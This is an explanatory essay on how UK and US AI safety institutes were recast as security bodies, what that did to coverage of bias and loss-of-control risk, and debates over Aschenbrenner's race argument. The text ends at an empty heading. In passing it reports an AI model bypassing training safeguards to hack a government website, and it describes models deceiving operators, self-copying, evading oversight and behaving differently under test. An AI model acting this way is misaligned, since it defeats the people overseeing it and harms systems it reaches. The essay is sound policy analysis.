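# AI safety work under national security institutions: effects on risk focus and accountability

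## What securitization means and how it reached AI safety bodies

AI safety work under national security institutions is the testing, research and threat assessment of advanced AI that governments carry out through intelligence services, defence bodies, or civilian institutes with a security remit. The civilian part began in November 2023, when Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI). The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute the same month, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In February 2025 the British government renamed its office the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation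 (CAISI). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Critics of the shift towards security fear that officials who look for attackers will overlook dangers without one, and that the public and legislatures will no longer be able to follow the work. Defenders reply that the gravest AI risks are security risks, and that security agencies have the knowledge and secret information needed to test for them. Scholars of international relations call this kind of shift securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional priority, powers or secrecy become acceptable.

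### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published securitization theory in 1998. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lays out the theory's parts and applies them to American AI policy. Securitization starts when someone with authority, the "securitizing actor", announces that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, the "referent object". The referent object was traditionally the nation-state, but scholars have since widened the idea to include anything from individuals to humanity as a whole. The securitizing actor also claims that the danger is urgent and that the usual procedures would take too long.

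So far the actor has made only a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if an audience accepts it, such as a parliament, the voters or allied governments. If the audience does, the actor gains room for extraordinary measures, which are steps outside conventional politics, such as secrecy or action without the normal constraints.

Suppose a minister worries about blackouts. She could treat them as an engineering problem by setting reliability standards, fining companies that miss them and publishing the outage figures. Or she could tell parliament that a hostile state is about to cut power to the country's hospitals, and ask for a classified programme with its own budget. The grid is the same in both cases, but how she presents the problem affects how much her audience will let her do and how much of it they will see.

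Securitization succeeds by persuading an audience, which may be right or wrong about the danger. Showing that ministers securitized AI therefore does not refute a government's AI policy. One still has to ask what the claim achieved and whether the danger justified what was given up.

On a later view, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include with a citation to work from 2003, an issue can also be securitized through practice, without a speech, when officials begin to handle it as a threat. This view looks for securitization in the routine decisions of security professionals about which dangers to test for, which departments to share results with, and what to classify. It is arguably the more useful version of the theory for an institute that tests AI models, since most of the choices that settle the institute's direction are of this kind and are not announced by ministers.

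Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threats from the language of risks. Officials who speak of threats name an adversary, stress urgency and justify secrecy. Those who speak of risks look for the underlying causes of a harm that may come later, which leads them to ask for precautions and safety margins. Ordinary politics differs from both in treating the issue as one good to be traded off against others.

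The two researchers coded 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organizations and news media, and counted how often ideas appeared together. "Adversary" appeared alongside "militarization" 18 times and alongside "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" appeared alongside "regulation" 19 times and never alongside "militarization". They also found that a government body's language seemed to depend on what kind of body it was. This is weak evidence that where a government puts its AI work affects which dangers the staff see. The researchers chose and coded the texts themselves, and the causation could run the other way, with governments that already see AI as a weapon assigning it to the people who deal with weapons.

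Safety researchers, as well as security officials, can securitize AI. Most of the American technical and scientific organizations in the sample presented AI as a possible threat to humanity as a whole, which scholars call "macrosecuritization". A researcher who warns of human extinction and asks for emergency treaties is making a securitizing move with a larger referent object (the thing to be protected). The two groups therefore disagree partly about whom the exceptional effort should protect.

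### Safety, security and three kinds of risk

In English, safety means protection from harm in general, including unintended harm, while security usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the British renaming by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, illustrates the difference with aviation safety, which deals with faulty aircraft, and airport security, which deals with attackers. The group complained that a government that worries only about AI misuse is like an airline that checks who the pilot is but ignores the state of the plane.

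The dispute involves three kinds of risk. One is misuse, in which a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to attack, defraud or injure. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, said his service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

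An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes a case that emerged in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The extreme worry is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

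Societal harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public information, come from the ordinary use of AI. One example, which the British government used in 2023, is a chatbot that gives users biased advice.

Misuse fits easily into a security remit because there is a culprit, but societal harms are a poor fit. For example, if a model gives worse advice to one group of users than to another, there may be no enemy to find and nothing to keep secret.

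Misalignment is hard to fit into a security framing because there may be no human attacker. The Australian intrusion may have happened without anyone ordering it, but to the people running the website it was still a cyberattack. Security officials describe such cases by treating the AI system itself as the adversary. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) quotes McCallum on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". A year later, according to LBC, he spoke of "facing an actor which is smarter than we are". A security framing therefore doesn't exclude misalignment by definition, but it may still change how people study it, because catching an opponent and finding a design fault are different jobs.

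### Two routes into security

A government can bring AI safety work under national security by relocating it or redefining it. Relocating it means giving the work to a security agency, whose rules on secrecy and oversight then apply. MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre is an example; it draws on expertise from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. Redefining it means leaving the work in a civilian body but rewriting that body's purpose in security terms. Both renamings in 2025 were redefinitions that left AISI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and CAISI in NIST.

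Relocation and redefinition are likely to cause different problems. Relocation threatens accountability directly, because the body's staff, methods and results may all become secret. After a redefinition, outsiders can still find the body, write to it and read what it publishes, so the first concern is what it has stopped studying. In practice governments mix the two. A civilian institute can share a team with an interior ministry or borrow a defence laboratory's scientists, and these partnerships can bring secrecy. A presidential order can also introduce it, as with Executive Order 14409, which covers AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

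### The British renaming

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in a 2023 speech. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, he said it would examine the full range of dangers, from bias, misinformation and other social harms to "the most extreme risks of all". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, issued on 2 November 2023, repeated the promise and gave humanity losing control of AI completely as the extreme case.

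The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), turned the promise into a list of four areas for early evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that would help malicious actors with cybercrime, disinformation, or biological and chemical science.
- Societal impacts, which took in psychological effects, privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy.
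- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to someone trying to break them.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Security and bias were both concerns from the start. The paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope, and ministers argued in it that only governments could run evaluations touching national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The planned evaluations also covered bias, and the government's possible research projects included tools for finding bias in training data.

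Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the name to "serious AI risks with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). According to the release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

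Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament twice. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department were handling, and that the change met public expectations of such a body. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the staff's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The word "always" in the statement is incompatible with a change of direction, which the letter's "will not" allows for.

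The claim of continuity holds easily for weapons and cyberattacks, since the 2023 paper put them first. It also has some support from the international AI safety summit at which the UK government launched the institute. The government chose only misuse and loss of control as the summit's main concerns, so societal harms had already taken second place in the wider programme. The claim does not hold for bias in the institute's official remit. The government told Parliament in 2023 that the institute would evaluate bias and discrimination, and in 2025 that it would not. McKeon (2025) reported the change in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

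Kyle's claim could still be true in another sense. A list of intended evaluations does not show what staff actually worked on, and if the institute had done little on bias by 2025, the minister was dropping a plan without changing the work. The official texts do not show whether this was the case, or what happened to the rest of the 2023 heading. Kyle excluded bias and free speech by name, although free speech was not on the original list of four areas, and he did not mention privacy or psychological effects.

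The press release of 14 February did not mention loss of control, and on the same day the Center for AI Policy concluded that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. That conclusion proved wrong within the month. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain must not ignore them. Misalignment therefore stayed within the remit, but it appeared at the end of the text and without the concrete list of behaviours from 2023. The AI Security Institute's current mission, as stated on its official page in November 2026, is broader and vaguer than either version: to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

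### The American renaming

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced CAISI on 3 June 2025 for reasons quite unlike Kyle's. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he said in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But he still used security framing himself. His next sentence promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", and most of the tasks that followed concern security.

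CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for the security of AI systems and help companies write voluntary standards. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI, and look for back doors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' products. Its partners would include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure US dominance of international AI standards.

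This list omits bias, discrimination and loss of control. Lutnick did not rule any of them out by name, and "such as" leaves some room for other risks. But the word "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to include in June 2025, when much of the case for worrying about it rested on forecasts and laboratory experiments. The word is less of an obstacle after the incidents of 2026. The passage on covert behaviour is similarly narrow, since it concerns systems that adversaries built, although an American model could in principle behave covertly too. The department did promise in general terms to look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

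Both announcements meet some of the criteria in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 theory, but not all. Each came from a minister with authority who named something to protect. Kyle wanted to protect British citizens, allies and democratic values from people who would turn AI against them. Lutnick wanted to protect American security and American companies, and he counted foreign regulators among the problems. But neither man proposed exceptional measures such as emergency powers or secrecy. Kyle set up a team and some partnerships. Lutnick kept the agreements voluntary and the evaluations unclassified, and he promised companies fewer constraints. On a strict reading of the theory, these were securitizing moves at most. The view that focuses on routines fits them better, because the two ministers changed which dangers to test for and which officials would work on them.

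### Later steps, to November 2026

Several later changes brought the institutes closer to the head of government. This is different from bringing them closer to the intelligence services, although the two overlap in places.

- 2025: McCallum said that British intelligence agencies needed to scope out risks from AI systems that may escape human control, The Independent reported.
- April 2026: The Commerce Department's new director for CAISI lost the job within days of getting it, according to the Associated Press.
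- July 2026: Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out.
- August 2026: Members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing its test reports, the Associated Press reported.
- 23 September 2026: AISI's new vice-chair also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the title of the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records.
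- Late September 2026: President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.
- October 2026: Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to make recommendations, TechRadar reported.
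- 12 October 2026: The White House planned to take in three senior officials from CAISI, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- 13 October 2026: McCallum announced MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre, LBC reported.
- 24 October 2026: The British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times.
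- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and that officials there had received a request to report informally to a White House office.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham cited a letter in which AISI warned that AI could outrun human oversight and control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

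## The view that a security remit abandons harms to the public

The groups that objected when Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025 mostly study what AI already does to people, and few of them minded the security work. According to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, called national security an essential duty of government and praised quick action on criminal misuse. But he complained that ministers had cut bias from the British institute's scope with no clear plan for who would take it up, and said someone still had to study what AI does to inequality, jobs and the environment.

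Birtwistle also thought the decision was bad politics. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Such a backlash would hinder the AI adoption that Kyle wanted. Kyle told Parliament that the change met public expectations and Birtwistle called it out of step with them, but neither cited a survey.

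Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told UKTN that security and transparency support each other. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would hand those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, and two Harvard students made a related case about the American renaming in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). They granted that security work produces measurable results, but thought it might be too narrow. "Safety", as they used the word, commits a government to reducing harm in general, including long-term risks. They noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to turn the institute into a single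 "front door" for companies dealing with government, and they saw the new CAISI as a step in that direction. They wanted CAISI to give public safety the same weight as national security and innovation.

Carvão and his co-authors also analysed the 10,068 public comments that the White House received while preparing its AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comments concerned a general plan and people who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public. "Public interest" could also describe almost anything a civil society group might write.

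### The argument in steps

None of these critics set out the whole argument, but their objections fit together roughly as follows:

1. A security remit exists to protect the state and its infrastructure.
2. Harms spread across many people, such as biased advice or lost privacy, have no attacker and do not threaten the state.
3. Such harms therefore fall outside the remit.
4. No other public body has the technical staff or the access to models that it would need to study them.

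The British remit does not quite fit the premise that a security remit favours the state. Kyle's list included fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm individuals without threatening the state. These crimes do involve an offender, though, and algorithmic bias usually does not. The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on the need for an attacker rather than on a supposed preference for the state.

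Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights an example of a harm with no adversary during its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The tax authority had used AI to look for people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the system had wrongly treated claimants as suspects when they had not permanently left. Some may have come home over the Irish land border, which the data did not show.

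A government can give an AI institute a security remit and still have it study bias. The AI Security Institute still lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas, and harms in both areas can occur without an attacker. Ministers chose to exclude bias explicitly, and other ministers could restore it without renaming the institute.

### The AI Now Institute's different complaint

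The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, worried that Britain's AI Safety Institute would do its security work badly, though it is often counted with these objectors. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, by the group's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, did not mention bias. Khlaaf read the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect that the safety institute might investigate the dangers, which include vulnerability to cyberattack and the possible extraction of sensitive training data by adversaries. But she warned that superficial checks might clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

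Khlaaf and Myers West make the full argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The paper begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk of everyday life, and a far lower design target.

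Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. He saw letting experts make that decision themselves as a mark of an autocratic society. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the United States largely kept to this division even during the nuclear arms race, when elected representatives and regulators helped set the thresholds for acceptable risk.

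Engineers can then turn a threshold into a failure rate. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000. To show that a system meets its threshold, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

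No government has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations filled the gap by giving old engineering terms looser meanings, which they call "safety revisionism". In Google DeepMind's safety framework, a safety case helps to set the target, whereas engineers would expect the target to be set beforehand. Other proposals call for developers to argue that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

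On this account, thresholds fell without anyone openly deciding to lower them. A developer can pass the newer kind of test without stating how often the system fails, and a military buyer who sees familiar terms may assume that the older standards still apply. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. An army therefore learns little about a targeting system from the underlying model's score on general puzzles. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used cell tower data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone.

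They fear that low standards will spread from the military to policing, energy and border control, since military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards. Their argument overlaps with Birtwistle's here, because the public would then live with systems that nobody had properly tested.

#### Why they blame existential-risk arguments too

The arms-race story gives governments a reason to hurry, since any delay seems to help China. Khlaaf and Myers West think that warnings about AI destroying humanity have made matters worse. In their view, such warnings shift the meaning of "safety" from the hazards of a system in use to guesses about what a future model might intend, and make AI sound so powerful that democracies must get it first. They saw the result when the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants instead. Safety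 had come to sound so speculative, they argue, that a politician could dismiss it along with the engineering that makes power plants reliable.

This is the least convincing part of the paper. It applies to people who warn of extinction and also urge rapid military adoption, but others with the same fear argue against rapid adoption. The Center for AI Policy worried about models that deceive people and resist shutdown, so it warned, much as Khlaaf did, against unreliable AI in electricity grids and on the battlefield. The word "speculative" has also become harder to defend since the Australian intrusion of 2026.

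The comparison with nuclear engineering is strongest for a system with a fixed job, such as choosing targets. It is harder to apply to a general model before release, because a safety case must specify the setting in which a system will be used, and nobody yet knows all the model's uses. In 2023 the UK government wrote that the institute's tests would not designate any system "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Khlaaf's warning therefore depends on whether defence officials treat a test as clearance anyway. She and Myers West cite the British institute as an example of the weaker approach, but they give no case of a British ministry relying on its tests in this way.

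Starr described an individual scale of harm, on which one person disabled for a year matters more than 365 people disabled for a day each. He thought democracies mix this scale with one that looks to society as a whole, while military organizations lean heavily towards the societal scale. This supports critics of a security remit where AI badly harms particular people, such as a family that wrongly loses its income. It supports them less on harms spread thinly over millions, because the individual scale discounts those harms.

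### The government's reply

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, asked the British government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer by the time he published. A spokesperson for the technology department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", and that the government would support regulators and market innovation to deal with bias. The claim is wrong about bias, which the 2023 founding paper listed under the heading "Evaluation priorities". Meyer also found that the institute had invited grant applications on topics including biased AI in transport and emergency services.

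The department claimed that others were handling bias, and Kyle named two programmes in his letter to Parliament, neither of which is a regulator. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. The department's work on AI assurance concerns methods for checking that organizations adopt AI safely.

A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a fuller answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that existing law on privacy and equality applies to AI as it does to any other technology, so the regulators who enforce it already cover harms from AI. Most of them act after a product's release, and the AI Security Institute adds an understanding of models before release.

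There are good reasons for this division of labour. Bias often depends on how an organization uses a system, and a regulator who knows the sector can judge that better than a laboratory studying the model alone. Under the founding paper, some of the work on societal harms was already expected to take place after release, using usage data and incident reports.

### Which other bodies cover bias and privacy

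At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none works on it exclusively, according to Computer Weekly. The three that matter most here are the EHRC, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Officials from all three described their regulators' powers to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026.

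| Body | Harms it covers | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies | Can demand evidence, including the data behind a system that seems to discriminate | Budget stuck at £17.1 million since 2012, with a small rise expected |
| ICO | Misuse of personal data, from model training to finished apps | Can investigate, and is gaining powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports | Covers only personal data and has no veto over new products |
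| Ofcom | Illegal content, and content harmful to children, on social media, search and pornography services | Can fine companies and ask courts to restrict access to a service | No power over legal disinformation aimed at adults; some chatbots fall outside its remit |

The ICO comes closest to being able to examine a frontier model. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the committee that the new technical reports would let it look "under the hood" at how companies build their systems and test them for bias. Outside experts would write the reports and the company would pay for them. But the ICO can approach a model only through the personal data in it, and Malcolm accepted that questions about regulating the models themselves remained open. For example, it isn't clear how someone could exercise their legal right to have their data deleted when it cannot be deleted from a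 trained model.

Stephenson said the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers, since its frozen budget amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom is better staffed, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, so critics would be wrong to claim that no other body has technical staff. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, knew of no British organization that regulates legal disinformation aimed at adults. That gap existed before the renaming, because Parliament had deliberately left such content out of the Online Safety Act.

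The critics have a stronger case about access. Witnesses from the EHRC and the ICO confirmed that neither body can refuse approval to a new AI product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, concluding in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute sees models early only because developers agree to it.

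How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Stephenson cited a Home Office report on the facial recognition algorithm for the police national database, which falsely matched black women at rates of up to 9.9%. She also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's software failed to recognize his face. Testing a chatbot before release would not have caught either problem, but a regulator can investigate both. The system still works slowly for individuals, and the driver needed the EHRC's support to bring a case he could not have afforded alone.

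It is less suited to a general model that thousands of companies build into their services. A bias in such a model could reach all their customers before any regulator had a complaint to investigate. No British body now has both the task of looking for such bias and the early access needed to do it.

The government has not checked systematically for other gaps either. A Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation in 2023. When Chi Onwurah asked Narayan about it in February 2026, he said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own. He pointed to chatbots outside the Online Safety Act as one gap that ministers had found and were moving to close. The ICO was less concerned about its own field. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation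 Of AI*, it told the committee that the problems AI raises for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The committee wants a new law and a statutory AI body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. This body could take on the testing for bias that Birtwistle wanted, even if ministers never returned it to the AI Security Institute. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single body might not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and law. They wrote that the government was expected to reply by 14 November 2026.

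## The view that national security framing makes loss of control likelier

Critics who worry mainly about misalignment fear that a government that sees AI as a contest between nations will rush to develop it and look for danger mostly in other countries, making loss of control more likely. The historical part of their case comes from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023. He worked in the Canadian foreign ministry's research and foresight division while finishing his doctorate, as Belfield (2023) recalls in *Nathan Sears*.

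### National securitization and macrosecuritization

Leaders can present a grave danger as a threat to their own state from its rivals, which is called national securitization. This usually leads to armed strength, deterrence and close attention to the balance of power. Macrosecuritization presents the danger as a threat to humanity, and calls instead for states to show restraint and accept limits on their sovereignty. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) counted mutual restraint among the means of protection.

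Suppose scientists in two rival countries learn to make a virus that could kill most people on earth. If both governments see the virus as a danger to everyone, they can close the laboratories and let each other's inspectors in. But if each sees it as a weapon the other may build, each will probably expand its own laboratory, which makes an accident more likely in both countries even though both governments are seeking security.

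### Sears's historical cases

In his doctoral thesis, Sears asked why the great powers sometimes agree that a danger threatens everyone and act on it, and sometimes don't. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), an essay that applies the thesis to AI, lists ten cases from it. Four were at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. The other six were failures: international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI, which Sears counted as a failure before any government had an AI safety institute.

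The attempt to control atomic energy is the closest parallel to the AI dispute. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). The agency would have taken over every technology involved in making nuclear weapons while still allowing nuclear power. Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations that June, and it failed. Deogin attributes the failure partly to the balance of power, since the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not forgo its own until the Americans gave theirs up. Scientists who wanted international control lost influence once the national security establishment took charge of the subject.

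Sears concluded that each serious failure occurred because the great powers found arguments for protecting the nation more persuasive than arguments for protecting humanity.

The cases fit this pattern but don't show what caused it. Sears counted a case as a failure when a credible warning about humanity's survival did not lead states to do enough about the danger. A government with strong reasons to keep a weapon will tend to describe it in national terms and also refuse to give it up, so those reasons may explain both the framing and the failure. The successes may also have required the great powers to give up less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas international control would have taken them away. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations of the nuclear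 and climate failures unconvincing. They look instead at how such warnings require people to think of humanity's time as finite.

Some of the cases could also be classified the other way. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reasonably argues that such treaties matter even when a state breaks them, since only Syria had recently claimed to have biological weapons and scientists could not admit to working on them. Belfield also thought Sears had overlooked the superpowers' agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles. That case matters for AI because both sides treated missile defence as a security matter and still restrained themselves.

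### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young investor, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called superintelligence "a matter of national security" and wrote that the United States "must win". He argued that AI that can do AI research might improve itself very quickly, and that the first country to build superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear deterrence. Once Washington and Beijing both understood this, he thought, neither could rely on a treaty, because whoever broke it first might win permanent dominance. He therefore wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, through a national effort he called "the Project", with security tight enough to stop China from stealing the model.

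Aschenbrenner argued for speed partly on safety grounds. A lead of one or two years, he wrote, would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right. The leading country could, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment research. A lead of a month or two would leave much less room. He also believed in democracy because he didn't know which values were right and wanted very different ones to flourish. He denied wanting American values to prevail because they were better.

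Deogin accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he describes. *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times, and only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized but aren't evidence of whether he was right.

Deogin's better argument is that a country that has mobilized to win a race will find it hard to stop and use its lead to work on safety. American officials worried during the Cold War about a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed. The people who had persuaded a government to start the AI Project would later have to persuade it that the rivalry was no longer so urgent.

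In a reply to Deogin's essay, Stephen Clare objected that it treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. He argued that describing AI as a shared danger won't make a treaty hold if the treaty is easy to break and the reward for breaking it is enormous. Deogin answered that this instability depends on a particular theory of how states behave, and that states concerned mainly with their own survival might prefer a stable balance. But Deogin admitted to missing Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, and conceded that the essay would not convince anyone who firmly shared Aschenbrenner's assumptions, including that alignment is fairly easy.

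Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation. He still wanted someone to compare the dangers of both strategies, since pursuing cooperation could also help dangerous technology spread or leave authoritarian governments secure. Another reader, Seth Herd, thought Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but was still more likely to be right about the best course.

Aschenbrenner and Deogin were arguing about a national programme to build superintelligence, whereas AISI and CAISI test models that companies build. The argument applies to these two bodies only if security framing also distorts their tests, hurries developers, or gives the testers a stake in what they test.

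### Looking for a hostile human

Security analysts usually ask who might want to do harm and whether they have the means. *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry's (2023) critique of Sears, distinguishes threats from risks in much the same way as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. Misalignment is mostly a risk until a model acts on it, so an analyst who waits for signs of hostile intent may notice it too late.

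Laboratories test for misuse and misalignment in different ways. To test for misuse, staff pose as a malicious user who wants help with something like a cyberattack, and measure how much help the model gives. To test for misalignment, they give the model ordinary instructions and watch for actions that nobody asked for. They also need to know whether it behaves differently when it can detect a test. A laboratory could become very good at testing for misuse and still learn little about what the model does without being asked.

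Aschenbrenner wrote that what kept him awake most was the possibility that "China, or another adversary" would steal an advanced model. But the same model could also be dangerous in American hands.

The best reply is that a security service can treat the AI system itself as the adversary, as MI5 has begun to do. Deogin allows for this, and writes that if officials saw advanced AI as the threat, their aim would be closer to protecting humanity than to beating a rival. Some defences also work against both people and models. A company that isolates a model from the internet and restricts who can copy it makes it harder for a foreign spy to steal the model and for the model to copy itself.

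A testing body that is biased towards looking for human misuse of AI can correct this by changing its tests and hiring people who study misalignment. Whether it will do so depends partly on what ministers ask of it.

### Rivalry and speed

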